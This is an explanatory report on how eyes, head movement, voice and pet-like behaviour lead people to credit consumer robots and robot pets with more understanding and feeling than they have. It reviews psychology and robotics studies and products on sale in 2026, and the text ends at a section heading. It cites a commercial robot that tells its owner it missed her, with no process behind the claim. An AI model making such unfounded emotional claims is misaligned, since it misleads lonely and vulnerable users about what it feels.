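# How eyes, movement, voice and pet-like behaviour lead people to overestimate what consumer robots understand and feel

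## What does it mean to overestimate a robot's understanding?

Consumer robots are made for homes, care and play. They include robot dogs, talking desk companions, and furry robot animals for hospital wards and people who live alone. Most have features that a person can read as signs of a mind, such as eyes, a purr, a voice or a head that turns. These features are cues, and a person makes an attribution when they respond to a cue by crediting the robot with a mental capacity, in words, ratings or behaviour. The attribution is inflated if it exceeds what the robot can do or what there is evidence that it feels. Psychologists and engineers have gathered a lot of evidence about what people attribute to robots, but it is harder to show that people attribute too much, because researchers must also assess the robot itself.

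Pip is an invented example of a robot pet, similar to products on the market in 2026. It is furry and the size of a cat, with round eyes on two small screens, microphones in its ears and touch sensors under its fur. It connects wirelessly to a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to produce fluent replies. Pip's owner notices three things it does every day.

| What Pip does | What the machinery does | What the owner may infer |
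|---|---|---|
| Turns its head towards a voice | Sound reaches one microphone a fraction of a millisecond before the other; software works out the direction from the delay and drives a motor in the neck | "It knows it's me", "it wants to hear what I say" |
| Purrs under a stroking hand | Sensors register pressure moving along the back; a program plays a purring sound, runs a small vibrating motor and raises a stored number labelled "mood" | "It likes this", "it is fond of me" |
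| Answers a spoken question | One program turns the speech into text, the language model writes a reply in the character that the maker specified, and another program speaks the reply | "It understands me", "it missed me today" |

Pip would turn its head for a radio too. The purr reflects a stored number that also steers what Pip does next, so an owner who remarks that Pip is in a good mood may predict its behaviour rather well, even though an engineer chose the number's label and could have called it "variable 7". The owner may be right that Pip's answers show understanding. If she mentions that her sister arrives on Friday and cannot stand noise, then asks what to do about Pip's morning song, a current language model can connect the two remarks and suggest turning the song off. But Pip did not miss her while it sat on its charger all day, because no process in it kept track of her absence.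 Real products also tell owners that they missed them. China Daily's *AI pet mkt cat's meow for the lonely* (2026) describes a fluffy robot in Shanghai that greets its owner with "Welcome home, Mommy. I missed you so much."

### Competence, understanding and feeling

An owner who says that her robot, Pip, "gets me" may mean that Pip is competent at tasks such as setting a timer or finding its charger. She may mean that it understands what she wants, even when she puts it badly. Or she may mean that it has feelings and is glad she is home. One of these can be present without another. A robot vacuum cleaner can clean a carpet without understanding anything. Pip could understand "fetch my glasses" perfectly and still fail because it has no hands. A newborn baby feels hunger but can do very little about it.

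A simple trial can answer most questions about what a robot can do. Testing whether it understands takes more work. An owner can reword a request, leave out half of it, say it sarcastically or refer to something from the day before, and see whether the replies still fit. Philosophers disagree about whether a machine that passed every such test would really understand, but an owner deciding what to ask of Pip only needs to know how well it does on them. There is no accepted test for whether a robot feels anything.

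Psychologists usually divide the mind differently, into agency, the perceived capacity to think, plan and control oneself, and experience, the perceived capacity to feel. The division comes from *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007), by Gray, Gray and Wegner. In 2,399 online surveys, people compared 13 characters two at a time, with each survey covering one capacity, such as the ability to feel pain. The characters included a baby, a frog, a family dog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Answers about 18 capacities fell along two dimensions. Experience covered hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, desire, personality, consciousness, pride, embarrassment and joy. Agency covered self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought. God scored high on agency and low on experience. The robot scored very low on experience and moderate on agency,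 as Broadbent, Kumar and colleagues (2013) note in *Robots with Display Screens*.

This distinction matters for how people treat a machine. Respondents' views on which character deserved punishment for causing a death correlated strongly with agency (0.82, against 0.22 for experience), while their reluctance to harm a character correlated strongly with experience (0.85, against 0.26 for agency). So an owner who thinks Pip plans and judges has reason to blame it for bad advice, and one who thinks it feels has reason to worry about shutting it in a cupboard.

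Experience is close to what the owner means by feeling. Agency covers both competence, such as memory and planning, and understanding, such as communication and recognizing emotion. A higher agency score could therefore mean that people think the robot is more capable or that they think it understands what they mean.

The two dimensions are also less settled than their popularity suggests. Gray and colleagues worked from average scores for each character, so their result describes how characters such as a baby, a frog and God differ from one another. In *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life* (2017), Weisman, Dweck and Markman called it premature to conclude that people think of mental life as having those two core parts. In *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally* (2024), researchers asked people about nearly the same list of capacities in a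 robot called George. In their first experiment, the answers fell into three groups, the third combining morality with the understanding of emotion. The researchers got two groups only when they set the analysis to produce two.

### The designer's part and the observer's part

Robot researchers have long used the word "anthropomorphism" both for a robot's resemblance to a person and for the human qualities people attribute to it. Axelsson and Shevlin (2026), in *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction*, cite a review of 57 studies that found seven definitions in use, though the most common choice was to give none.

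Phillips and de Visser (2026), in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, distinguish humanlikeness from anthropomorphism. Humanlikeness is a property of the design, the extent to which it includes features that mimic a human. Anthropomorphism is the observer's inference that the robot has human traits. For example, when a robot moves away as someone approaches, one onlooker concludes that it is frightened, while another concludes from the same movement that it is politely making room.

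Combining the two ideas gives four outcomes. People may attribute human traits to a humanlike robot, which Phillips and de Visser call aligned anthropomorphism, or they may not, despite its humanlike features. People may also attribute human traits to a machine that nobody designed to look or act human, or they may see it as non-human. Sony's robot dog Aibo falls into this last category, "appropriate non-human interpretation", because people treat it as a pet and not as a person. But Aibo is not an animal either, and an owner who believes that it is lonely has overestimated it, whether she imagines a person's loneliness or a dog's. The categories depend on whether an interpretation fits the robot's design, not on whether it is true, and "aligned" attributions may be among the most exaggerated.

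Phillips and de Visser explain that designers make robots look like animals to draw on people's familiar ways of dealing with living creatures while avoiding expectations the robots cannot meet, such as managing a calendar. A robot pet that answers in full sentences presumably leads people to expect more of it.

Axelsson and Shevlin call the designer's imitation of human traits anthropomimesis, and they give it a separate name mainly to help assign responsibility. They would hold the user more responsible for an attribution that comes from that user's idiosyncrasies, and the designer more responsible for one that follows directly from aggressive imitation. When users are children or people with cognitive impairments, for example, they allow that the developer may be responsible even if the robot imitates humans only slightly. They also distinguish weak imitation, which is limited to surface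 features such as a voice, from robust imitation, which comes much closer to human patterns of thought and behaviour. Their example of weak imitation is ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that matched keywords, and their example of robust imitation is ChatGPT. They suggest that a robot running on a language model might count as robust in conversation, but they find it less obvious how the terms apply to machines with bodies.

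### How researchers measure attributions

Most studies rely on rating scales. The best known are the Godspeed questionnaires, which Bartneck, Kulić and colleagues (2009) published in *Measurement Instruments for the Anthropomorphism, Animacy, Likeability, Perceived Intelligence, and Perceived Safety of Robots*. Bartneck (2023) counts translations into 19 languages in *Godspeed Questionnaire Series*. Participants rate a robot on five-point scales between pairs of opposite words. The pairs include machinelike/humanlike and unconscious/conscious for anthropomorphism, dead/alive and apathetic/responsive for animacy, and incompetent/competent and foolish/sensible for perceived intelligence. Likeability and perceived safety have their own pairs.

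The questionnaires are quick to use but have well-known faults. The anthropomorphism score combines ratings of consciousness with ratings of "moving rigidly/moving elegantly", so smoother movement can raise it even if no one attributes more of a mind to the robot. The pair artificial/lifelike appears under both anthropomorphism and animacy. *Warmth and Competence to Predict Human Preference of Robot Behavior* (2020) describes an analysis of 215 people's answers in which several anthropomorphism items fitted better under animacy, and vice versa. An expert review, the HRI Scale Database's *Godspeed scale* (2024), gives the series 23 per cent on a checklist of good scale construction and records no test of validity.

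Bartneck and colleagues say that the scores are for comparing robots and have no absolute meaning, which is the biggest limitation for studying overestimation. Suppose Pip averages 3.8 for intelligence with its eyes on and 3.3 with them off. The eyes made a difference, but we can't tell whether either score is too high or too low, because nobody knows what the right score for Pip would be.

Questions from the agency and experience list are more directly about the mind. In *A Robot by Any Other Frame* (2020), participants rated a single robot's capacities from "not capable at all" to "extremely capable". The people who judged George marked how far they agreed with statements such as "George can experience fear". These answers separate feeling from planning, which the Godspeed scales do not. But someone who agrees that George can experience fear may mean only that he acts frightened. Datteri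 (2025) observes in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots* that few studies set out to examine whether people believe that a robot's mind exists.

The implicit association test measures how quickly people sort words and pictures, rather than asking for their considered answers. In the classic version, people sort flowers, insects, pleasant words and unpleasant words using two keys, so that each key serves two categories. If they sort faster when flowers share a key with pleasant words than when insects do, researchers infer that they associate flowers more strongly than insects with pleasantness. In robot studies, the pictures show robots or humans and the words stand for high or low agency or experience. Some studies use both direct questions and the implicit test. In one, described in heise online's *People are more likely to attribute consciousness to robots with eyes*, 200 people answered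 questions about pictures of robots with and without eyes, such as whether the robot could control itself or feel emotions, and 100 took the implicit test. Jari Hietanen, who led the study, treats the implicit result as a sign of early, preconscious processing, according to Tampere University's *Eyes affect our perception of a humanoid robot's mind* (2025).

That interpretation is open to dispute. Schimmack (2021), in *Invalid Claims About the Validity of Implicit Association Tests*, found no evidence that the tests capture anything implicit. He was criticising their use to measure differences between individuals, whereas robot researchers mostly compare one set of pictures with another, so his criticism applies less here. Even so, after a lifetime of seeing eyes on creatures that feel, people could quickly link a face with eyes to a word for feeling without believing that this robot feels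 anything.

In *Real-World Implicit Association Task for Studying Mind Perception*, Pekçetin, Evsen and colleagues (2024) had people watch a humanoid robot called Pepper and a human actor live, through a screen that could turn opaque. The robot and the actor took turns performing the same eight actions, including waving, saluting and jogging. After six seconds the screen went opaque, and the participant clicked "High" or "Low" for the agency or experience that the action required. Software recorded how long they took and how much the mouse wavered. The choice was therefore explicit, although the task is called implicit. The 55 participants chose high experience less often for the robot than for the human, and they hesitated longer over the robot. They chose high agency more often for the robot. Few participants can have thought that Pepper plans better than a person. The researchers suspect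 that people expected little of it, and they quote one surprised remark: "They perform almost the same!" Ratings of a robot evidently reflect what people expected of robots beforehand.

Behaviour is the remaining source of evidence, and Bartneck and colleagues consider it much more reliable than the alternatives, though laborious to score. Physiological signals such as heart rate and skin conductivity indicate arousal but cannot separate anger from joy. In *Explain yourself! Effects of Explanations in Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), people bet on which robot would win a game, and their choices were used to measure how competent they thought the robots were. Bets don't measure whether people think a robot has feelings, however, and most actions have several possible causes. A visitor who says goodnight to Pip may believe it has feelings, or may be doing it for a five-year-old who is watching.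 *Mental State Attribution to Robots* (Thellman, de Graaf and Ziemke, 2022) reviewed 155 studies and found that what people report sometimes conflicts with what their behaviour or brain activity suggests.

### When an attribution is inflated

All these methods measure only the person. For competence and testable understanding, it is easy in principle to test the robot as well. A researcher could ask Pip's owner how many of 20 ordinary requests it will handle correctly, then make the requests. If she says 18 and Pip manages 11, she has overestimated it by 7. If she says 6, she has underestimated it. Neither error is in itself overtrust, which means relying on a robot more than its reliability warrants.

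Experiments on cues more often compare two versions of a robot, which supports a narrower conclusion. If people rate a robot's thinking more highly when it has eyes, and the eyes add nothing to its abilities, the two ratings cannot both be accurate. But people may be overrating the robot with eyes or underrating the one without. People who see only a picture might also reasonably guess that a maker who paid for eyes paid for better software.

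An owner's estimate of her robot's understanding should be compared with what that particular product can do, and this standard has changed as robots have improved. In 2009 Bartneck and colleagues described robots that behaved more or less at random while users saw patterns in the behaviour and took them for intelligence. An owner at that time who thought her robot pet followed a rambling request was almost certainly wrong. The owner of a pet with a current language model may well be right, and the limits of older robots are no reason to call her estimate inflated. But having a language model doesn't guarantee that a robot can follow a request or carry it out. Microphones miss words in a noisy kitchen, a maker may choose a small, cheap model, and a body without hands limits what the robot can do about a request it has understood.

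A touch sensor, a sound file and a stored mood number can make a robot purr when it is stroked, but they give no reason to think that it enjoys the stroking. Philosophers and scientists disagree about whether language models could have feelings. Some take the possibility seriously, while others hold that feeling requires a living body. A model's own statements are weak evidence either way because it learned to make them from human writing. An owner who is certain that her robot feels pleasure has gone beyond the evidence, even if nobody can prove her wrong.

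### What is on sale in late 2026

Current robot pets use quite different cues. *Japan's entertainment robots diversify with AI, offer comfort* (2026), a Kyodo report in The Straits Times, describes several Japanese examples. Sony's Aibo, first released in 1999, moves like a dog and reacts to what happens around it. Mirumi, from the Tokyo company Yukai Engineering, clips onto a bag and moves its head in response to sound or touch. Casio's Moflin apparently becomes more emotionally expressive the more people pet or hug it. Since February, Casio has supplied it to a Tokyo hospital to keep children company on the wards. Sharp's Poketomo, a palm-sized meerkat, talks in a frank, unpretentious way.

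Talking robot pets are getting cheaper. SwitchBot announced the KATA Friends mini in November and plans to start selling it on 16 February 2027 for 17,980 yen, according to ケータイ Watch's *SWITCHBOT、AIペット「KATAフレンズmini」を2月16日発売* (2026). In China, the smartphone maker Nubia launched iMoochi in July. It combines more cues than most, with round screens for eyes, fur over touch sensors, yawning, displays of hunger, reactions to temperature, and software that processes commands in ordinary language. China Daily lists Huawei's Smart Hanhan, Ropet and Fuzozo among its rivals.

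The most ambitious claims concern a product that is not yet on sale. In May 2026, Colin Angle, former head of the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, unveiled a furry prototype called a Familiar. *The AI experts behind this adorable robot* (Banino, 2026) reports that sales should begin in 2027. The robot nuzzles an owner who seems stressed and nudges one who has stared at a phone for too long. Its makers say that it learns to recognise people's routines, feelings and moods. Ira Renfrew, a co-founder of the company, told Banino that a Familiar will notice a long spell of disengagement "the way another person would". A camera and a timer could detect that someone has hardly moved for an hour, but to notice as another person would, a Familiar would also have to distinguish boredom from grief or absorption in a book. Buyers would need to see that ability tested.

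## Do eyes and movement make a robot seem to have a mind?

iMoochi has two round screens for eyes, and Mirumi's main feature is a head that turns. Neither feature makes a robot any better at understanding its owner. A displayed eye need not have a camera behind it, which matters for privacy too, and a motor can turn a head whether or not the software has recognised anybody. Yet people in experiments generally credit a robot with more of a mind when it has eyes, and certain ways of moving have much the same effect on them.

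### Robots with and without eyes

The most direct evidence on eyes comes from *The impact of eyes on attributions of agency and experience in humanoid robots* (2026), a study of robot pictures that Jari Hietanen led and published with Samuli Linnunsalo and Dennis Küster. According to Dolan's *The presence of robot eyes affects perception of mind* (2026), the researchers used an AI image generator to make 48 realistic, full-length pictures of humanoid robots. Each robot came in two versions, one with eyes and one with the eyes digitally removed. The robots had either a child's or an adult's proportions, and either a humanlike face or a display screen.

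Each of the 200 raters saw 24 of the pictures and rated each robot from one to nine on four questions. Robots with eyes got higher ratings for both agency and experience, and eyes made more difference on childlike robots than on adult ones. According to Tampere University, the result was the same whether the eyes were on a screen or set into a face. Robots with screens also got slightly higher ratings overall, which the researchers suspect is because people associate screens with advanced computers. Neither Dolan nor the university reports how many points the eyes added.

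The implicit association test used pictures of five of the robots. One group of 51 people sorted the pictures together with words for high or low agency, such as "planful" and "mindless". The other 49 people sorted them with words for high or low experience, such as "sensitive" and "unfeeling". Both groups linked robots with eyes more readily to the words for high agency or experience.

Removing the eyes weakened the link between robots and feeling more among participants with a strong interest in new technology than among others. The researchers suggest that enthusiasts already expect modern robots to have some feeling, and that a blank face upsets this expectation. More generally, a humanoid face with its eyes erased may look damaged or unfinished, and people may have marked the eyeless robots down for that reason. If so, the experiments overstate what eyes would add to a machine that looks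 complete without them, such as a robot vacuum cleaner.

Linnunsalo told Dolan that still pictures cannot show how far the effect extends to robots that move or speak. All the participants came from Western, English-speaking countries, and people elsewhere may read a direct gaze differently. The participants rated only humanoid robots, not robot pets, although a childlike humanoid is somewhat like a furry pet with a big head and round eyes.

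*Robots with Display Screens* reports similar evidence from a real robot, which helped 30 people take their blood pressure, once with a humanlike face on its screen, once with a silver face and once with no face. They rated the faceless version lowest for both agency and experience. The published statistics imply that the display accounted for about 24 per cent of the variation within each person's agency ratings and 28 per cent for experience, both large effects by the usual conventions. But the humanlike face did not score significantly higher than the silver one on either dimension, so the clear difference was between a face and no face. Everyone met all three versions and could easily see what the experimenters had changed, so some may have given the ratings they thought were expected.

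Participants in that experiment found the silver face the eeriest, although they attributed the most mind to the humanlike one. Schein and Gray's *The eyes are the window to the uncanny valley* offers a possible explanation. They argue that people expect adults to have both agency and experience, animals and children to have only experience, and robots to have only agency. Strange eyes suggest a mind that doesn't match any of these expectations. A designer who gives a robot odd-looking eyes may therefore persuade people that it has a mind and also put them off.

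### Does attention explain the effect?

Hietanen's team explain their result through attention. Eyes draw a viewer's attention to the head, and they seem to point at something. A robot that points its eyes at the cat rather than the curtains appears to have picked out the cat, and picking something out seems to require a mind that notices it. That last inference is wrong for Pip, the invented robot pet, which locates sounds without doing anything an owner would call noticing.

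If the account is right, people should react differently to a robot's gaze when they think there is no mind behind it, and follow the gaze less when something blocks the robot's view. People who follow its gaze more should also see more of a mind in it. Experiments with physical robots bear on all three predictions, and the results are mixed.

In *Psychophysiological responses to eye contact with a humanoid robot*, Linnunsalo, Küster and colleagues (2023) introduced 68 people to NAO, a small humanoid with lights in its eyes, in one of two ways. For 33 participants, NAO stood up, turned to face them, said "Hi, I'm NAO!" and gestured. The experimenters called it by its name and invited participants to test whether it could follow them with its gaze. For the other 35, it stood motionless on a metal support with its charging cable showing. The experimenters called it "the robot", and participants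 turned its head with the arrow keys on a keyboard.

Each participant then sat about a metre from the same robot, with a panel between them that could switch from opaque to clear. Each time the panel cleared, NAO's head pointed either straight at the participant or well to one side, while electrodes recorded brain activity, facial muscle activity, skin conductance and heart rate.

Some responses depended only on whether the robot's head faced the participant. When it did, a brain response associated with processing faces was stronger about 160 milliseconds after the panel cleared, and the cheek muscles used in smiling became more active. Both effects appeared in both groups, including the people who had just steered the head with a keyboard. A later brain response, between 300 and 400 milliseconds, was stronger for direct gaze only among people who had met the apparently autonomous robot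 (d = 0.42). Linnunsalo and colleagues link this response to orienting attention, and possibly to working out what another mind intends.

A robot's face can make people smile even when they have good reason to think that no mind is watching them, but feeling watched seems to take more than eyes. The team cite an earlier experiment from their laboratory, in which people's bodily responses to NAO's gaze weakened when they believed that a one-way window prevented it from seeing them. In both cases, a belief about the robot's mind, or at least its sight, changed how people reacted to its eyes. According to the attention account, the eyes influence the belief, but the influence probably runs both ways. Hechler, Tidoni and colleagues note in *The influence of human agency beliefs on ascribing gaze-signalled communicative intent* that earlier research has found that thinking of an agent as sentient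 affects how people interpret its gaze.

People tend to look where someone nearby turns to look. In *Can the robot "see" what I see?*, Morillo-Mendez, Stower and colleagues (2023) placed the robot NAO between two screens. NAO turned its head towards one of them, and about a quarter of a second later a letter appeared on one screen or the other. Participants had to identify the letter as fast as they could. They knew that the robot's movement did not predict where the letter would appear, but they still answered faster when it appeared on the screen that NAO faced. For half of the session, barriers blocked NAO's view of the screens.

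Among the 46 people whose data the researchers analysed, the median advantage was 13 milliseconds with a clear view and 9 milliseconds with a blocked one. The drop is small but statistically significant, and it suggests that people took some account of what the robot could "see". Most of the advantage remained when the view was blocked. Much of what looks like a response to another mind could therefore be a habit of following anything that points. Morillo-Mendez and colleagues point out that arrows can also shift people's attention, and no one thinks an arrow has a mind. In a previous experiment by the same group, people followed the direction of NAO's head even when it had its back to them and they could not see its eyes.

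The participants were also unusual, since 63 per cent had seen NAO before and the same share had taken part in robot research. A barrier changes the scene itself, so some of the four-millisecond difference may have nothing to do with what people thought NAO could see.

An experiment with iCub, a humanoid robot with movable eyes, raises a more serious problem for the attention account. In *Repetitive Robot Behavior Impacts Perception of Intentionality and Gaze-Related Attentional Orienting*, Abubshait and Wykowska (2020) had people do 96, 176 or 256 rounds of a similar letter task in front of the robot. Before and after the task, participants looked at pictures of iCub in everyday scenes and moved a slider between a mechanical description (0) and a mental one (10), such as "iCub pretends to be a gardener".

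| Rounds of the task | Average score before | Average change afterwards | Gaze-following advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 4.20 | +0.57 | 8 ms |
| 176 | 3.18 | +0.58 | 13 ms |
| 256 | 3.98 | +0.08 | 15 ms |

Gaze following was strongest in the group whose view of iCub hardly changed. The last two columns would rise together if following a robot's gaze led people to see a mind in it. Abubshait and Wykowska suggest that people look for intentions to make sense of behaviour, and lose that motive once the behaviour becomes predictable. Owners could therefore become less inclined to see intentions in a robot pet as they watch it go through its repertoire every day. But the pandemic stopped recruitment at 27 of a planned 63 people, and the researchers analysed data from only 26. One of their estimates puts the chance that the shortest and longest sessions differed in their effect on attributed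 intention at only 30 per cent. Watching iCub turn towards one of two screens 256 times is also not much like living with a robot that has dozens of tricks.

The average score was below the midpoint in every group, both before and after. Participants leaned towards mechanical descriptions even while a robot repeatedly opened its eyes, looked straight at them and then turned to a screen.

The kind of eyes may matter too. *The temporal context of eye contact influences perceptions of communicative intent* found that eye contact had similar effects on whether people thought humanlike agents and robots were trying to communicate. The robots in that study had anatomically humanlike eyes. Studies that did find a difference between humans and robots used NAO, whose eyes are fixed, or Baxter, which has schematic eyes on a screen. Many robot pets have eyes more like Baxter's, so results from experiments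 with realistic eyes may not apply well to them.

### What kinds of movement suggest a mind

Movement can suggest a mind even without eyes. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a short film of two triangles and a disc moving in and around a rectangle with a flap that opened like a door. They asked 34 of the students simply to write down what happened. All but one described the shapes as living things, usually people, and described fights, chases and escapes. Heider and Simmel had designed the movements to give this impression, so the film shows that motion can be enough to suggest a mind, but not which aspects of the motion are responsible.

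A robot vacuum cleaner moves in several ways that probably make it seem to have a mind. It leaves its charger when nobody has touched it. People can see what makes a ball roll when something hits it, but they can't see what starts the vacuum cleaner, so they may imagine a cause, such as wanting to go. It also appears to have a goal, because it goes round a chair leg and ends up at its charger whatever the route. It responds to events, for instance by turning away when somebody puts a foot in front of it. The timing of its movements also varies, and uneven pauses can look like hesitation, whereas a pause of exactly two seconds at every wall would look mechanical.

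Each of these behaviours has an ordinary mechanical explanation, such as a timer, a map, a bumper switch or a delay that depends on the state of the carpet. A maker can also add uneven pauses with a random number generator, which costs almost nothing and doesn't make the robot understand any more than it did before.

In *"My Roomba Is Rambo"* (2007), Ja-Young Sung and colleagues described owners who named their robot vacuum cleaners and called them "he" or "she". People also name boats, so this is weak evidence of what the owners believe. But it shows that a flat disc with no face can prompt some of the same behaviour as a robot pet.

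Research on robots gives some support to the list. Abubshait and Wykowska mention unexpected actions, reactions to what a person does, and cheating among the things that lead people to explain a robot's behaviour by its intentions. *A Theory of Social Agency for Human-Robot Interaction* describes the view of Levin and colleagues that natural-looking movement or gaze can influence how much agency people attribute, as can the observer's loneliness.

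Yoshihiro Nakata and colleagues built an edible robot from gelatine, with two air chambers inside. It swayed from side to side when they pumped air into the chambers in turn, and stretched lengthwise when they filled both at once. Shimoyama, Kume and colleagues (2026), in *Edible agents with perceptible minds*, report that people rated the robot higher for emotion, animateness, intelligence and taste when it swayed than when it stretched. The material and the pump were the same, and neither movement required more intelligence than the other, so the pattern of movement is the obvious explanation for the difference in ratings.

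The timing of small eye movements may also matter. In *Mind the Eyes*, Ghiglino, Willemse and colleagues (2021) had people watch an avatar of a humanoid robot and a human perform the same behaviours on a screen. They concluded that an artificial agent's behaviour is easier to interpret when it closely resembles a human's. Robot programmers already assume this. For example, Abubshait and Wykowska set iCub's eye movements to take 200 milliseconds and its neck movements 400, to make them smoother and more natural.

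The role of blinking is more speculative. Linnunsalo and colleagues found no difference in participants' skin conductance between NAO's direct and averted gaze, although their laboratory had found one twice before. In the earlier experiments, the lights in NAO's eyes went off briefly, like a blink. The team left the blink out this time because they expected it to make even the keyboard-controlled robot seem intentional. They now suspect that a three-second stare without a blink also made the "autonomous" robot less convincing. No one has established that the missing blink caused the different result, but running the experiment with and without the blink would test this.

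### Appearance against behaviour

Shimoyama and colleagues mention two earlier studies which suggest that appearance and behaviour affect different aspects of the mind people see in a robot. In one, people rated robots with a humanlike appearance higher for experience than mechanical-looking ones. In the other, a robot's behaviour affected its perceived agency, while its appearance had no significant effect.

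The NAO experiment fits this division. Both groups faced the same robot with the same eyes, but those who had watched it stand up, greet them and follow them with its gaze rated it much higher for agency. The published figures correspond to a d of about 1.0 for agency, compared with about 0.5 for consciousness. Ratings of its capacity for pain and other feelings did not differ significantly. The differences can't be attributed to movement alone, because the autonomous robot also spoke, and the experimenters talked about it as if it acted by choice.

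Although the difference in agency was large, participants were not, on average, convinced that even the autonomous NAO had a mind. They rated each statement from −4 (strong disagreement) to 4 (strong agreement). Across the seven statements about agency, the average was about 0.2 for the autonomous robot, which is close to neutral, and −1.5 for the controlled one, which is mild disagreement.

Other findings do not fit this division between looks and behaviour. In Hietanen's pictures, eyes raised perceived agency as well as perceived experience, although the robots did nothing. Shimoyama and colleagues found that a change in behaviour can raise perceived experience. They developed the gelatine robot further, giving it thin arms, eyes drawn in edible ink and a loudspeaker under the table. They then filmed it in two roles and showed both videos to 1,094 Japanese adults.

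In one video, the robot sways as it answers a person's worries in a calm, low voice. In the other, it babbles like a baby and reacts to a waving hand, an inflating toy and a bell. Viewers rated the robot higher for agency in the adviser video and higher for experience in the baby video. Both differences were large (r = 0.80 and 0.72, where 0 means no consistent difference between the videos and 1 means the difference always goes the same way).

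Voice and movement changed together, so the videos cannot separate their effects. The person in the baby video also comments on the robot's supposed emotions, for instance by asking whether it was surprised, which strongly prompts viewers to attribute emotions to it. The scores compare one video with the other, so they don't show whether viewers thought the apple-flavoured gelatine robot had much of a mind in either role. The attributions were only weakly related to how people felt about eating the robot, with correlations of 0.09 to 0.19 between the two kinds of mind and either reluctance or guilt.

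A robot without a human shape can also affect how people perceive time. People judge the gap between an action and its result to be shorter when they act voluntarily, and sometimes when they watch someone else act. *Observed non-humanoid robot actions induce vicarious agency when perceived as social actors* (2025) reports two experiments with Cozmo, a palm-sized toy on tracks. The gap seemed shorter when people perceived the toy as a social actor, but not when they perceived it as an object. The robot's shape evidently did not determine the effect, since people could perceive the same toy either way. Cozmo has eyes on a small screen, so the experiments did not test movement alone. They also measured perceptions of who or what causes an event, not whether people think the toy can feel.

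### Eyes on a moving robot

In *The influence of eye position on the animacy impression*, Kawabe, Akiyama and Yokosaka (2025) put eyes on the top surface of a cube-shaped robot that followed a smooth but random path. Participants rated how far it seemed to be a live animal, to have intentions and to move under its own power. All these impressions were stronger when the eyes were on the leading side than when they were on the opposite side or at right angles to the movement.

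The cube's path was random, but eyes at the front made its movement look more deliberate. The attention account would predict this, since the cube then seemed to be looking where it was going. Familiarity might also explain it, because most animals have their eyes at the front. Under either explanation, the effect of eyes depends on whether they match the direction of movement. A robot pet that walks one way while its displayed eyes stare in another may seem less alive than its maker intended.

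*Seeing Minds in Others* (Martini, Gonzalez and Wiese, 2016) used images ranging from mechanical robots through humanoid robots to humans. Attributions of mind stayed flat from mechanical to humanoid robots and rose only when human features appeared, which suggests that making a robot somewhat more humanoid does not make it seem to have more of a mind. This is hard to reconcile with Hietanen's results, because those robots were all humanoid and eyes still made a difference. The findings agree if eyes count as one of the human features that raise attributions of mind. But the silver face on the blood-pressure robot was hardly human, and it still raised ratings above those for a blank screen.

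Researchers also disagree about people's first reaction to a robot. Hietanen's team treat the link between eyes and minds as rapid and automatic. Levin and colleagues argue that people at first distinguish sharply between humans and machines, and start to treat them alike only on further thought, for example after a robot defies their expectations. Both could be right, because the implicit association test compared robots with eyes to robots without them, not to people. Someone may connect eyes with feeling in a fraction of a second and still place every robot far below a human.

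Eyes can also make people work less well with a robot. In *The Robot Eyes Don't Have It*, Pilacinski, Pinto and colleagues studied eye gaze on collaborative robots, which share tasks with human workers. People trusted the robots with eyes marginally more but performed worse with them. One possible reason is that the eyes distract people from the job by drawing their attention to wherever the robot is looking. In the letter experiments, people followed NAO's head even after the experimenters had told them that it carried no useful information.

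## What does a voice add, and what changes when the robot can hold a conversation?

A robot's gaze can suggest that it has noticed something, but a talking robot can also tell its owner what it supposedly noticed. People can judge a talking robot by how it sounds, including its pace, pauses and intonation, and by what it says, including whether its words fit what they have just told it. A maker can improve either without the other. For example, Pip could recite the same three sentences in a very human voice, or give sensible advice about its morning song in a monotone.

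### How the robot sounds

In four experiments reported in *Mistaking Minds and Machines*, Schroeder and Epley (2016) asked people whether a human or a computer had produced some words. People who heard the words spoken were more likely to infer a human author than people who read them. As a result, people were more likely to mistake a person's words for a machine's when they read them, and a computer-generated script for a person's when they heard it. Watching someone perform the script in a subtitled video made no such difference compared with reading it.

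In their fourth experiment, Schroeder and Epley removed the natural variation in pace and intonation from speech, and it lost its advantage over text. Evidently, hearing a voice isn't enough by itself to suggest a human mind.

A likely reason is that intonation carries signs of how the speaker arrived at the words, which text leaves out. People slow down when they are searching for a word, hurry through things they have said many times, and stress what matters most. "I thought *you* fed the cat" is an accusation, while "I *thought* you fed the cat" may be an apology. A person has to know what they mean in order to stress the right word, so well-placed stress is good evidence of thought in people. But speech software learns from recordings which patterns of pitch and timing usually go with which words, so it can pause as if searching for a word that another program has already supplied.

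Schroeder and Epley's participants judged who had created the words, not whether a talking device has a mind. An owner might assume a person wrote all of Pip's lines and still regard Pip as a toy.

A more recent experiment used a modern synthetic voice and found only a small effect. Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2026), in *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models*, showed 1,485 American adults a simulated assistant on a screen. Participants submitted 20 ready-made questions on topics such as cooking and medication. Some only read the answers, while others also heard them. Going by the published figures, the voice added about half a point to a humanlikeness score out of 25. Listeners also rated the answers as slightly more accurate, although the words were identical.

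The voice made the assistant seem a little more competent and humanlike, but it had no significant effect on ratings of consciousness. When people explained whether the assistant seemed like a real person, those who had heard it were more likely to mention a robotic style. Apparently, a synthetic voice can remind listeners that they are dealing with a machine. The assistant had no body and people couldn't converse freely with it, so a talking robot pet might well produce a different result.

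For *Talking body* (2024), Haresamudram, Torre and colleagues made videos in which either a smart speaker or a humanoid robot used one of four voices, ranging from less to more human. Both the body and the voice affected how humanlike people found the device, and the voice may have mattered more. Neither significantly affected trust, but Cohn and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people trusted a self-driving car more when it had a name and a human voice.

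*Talking with Robots* (2019) argues that humanlike voices encourage users to overestimate a device's command of language and ability to think. It proposes matching a robot's voice, looks and behaviour to its weakest ability. In 2019 that would have meant giving most robot pets a toy-like voice. The advice is harder to apply to a robot with a current language model, because its command of language may be good enough to justify a humanlike voice even though its sight and hands are not.

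### What the robot says

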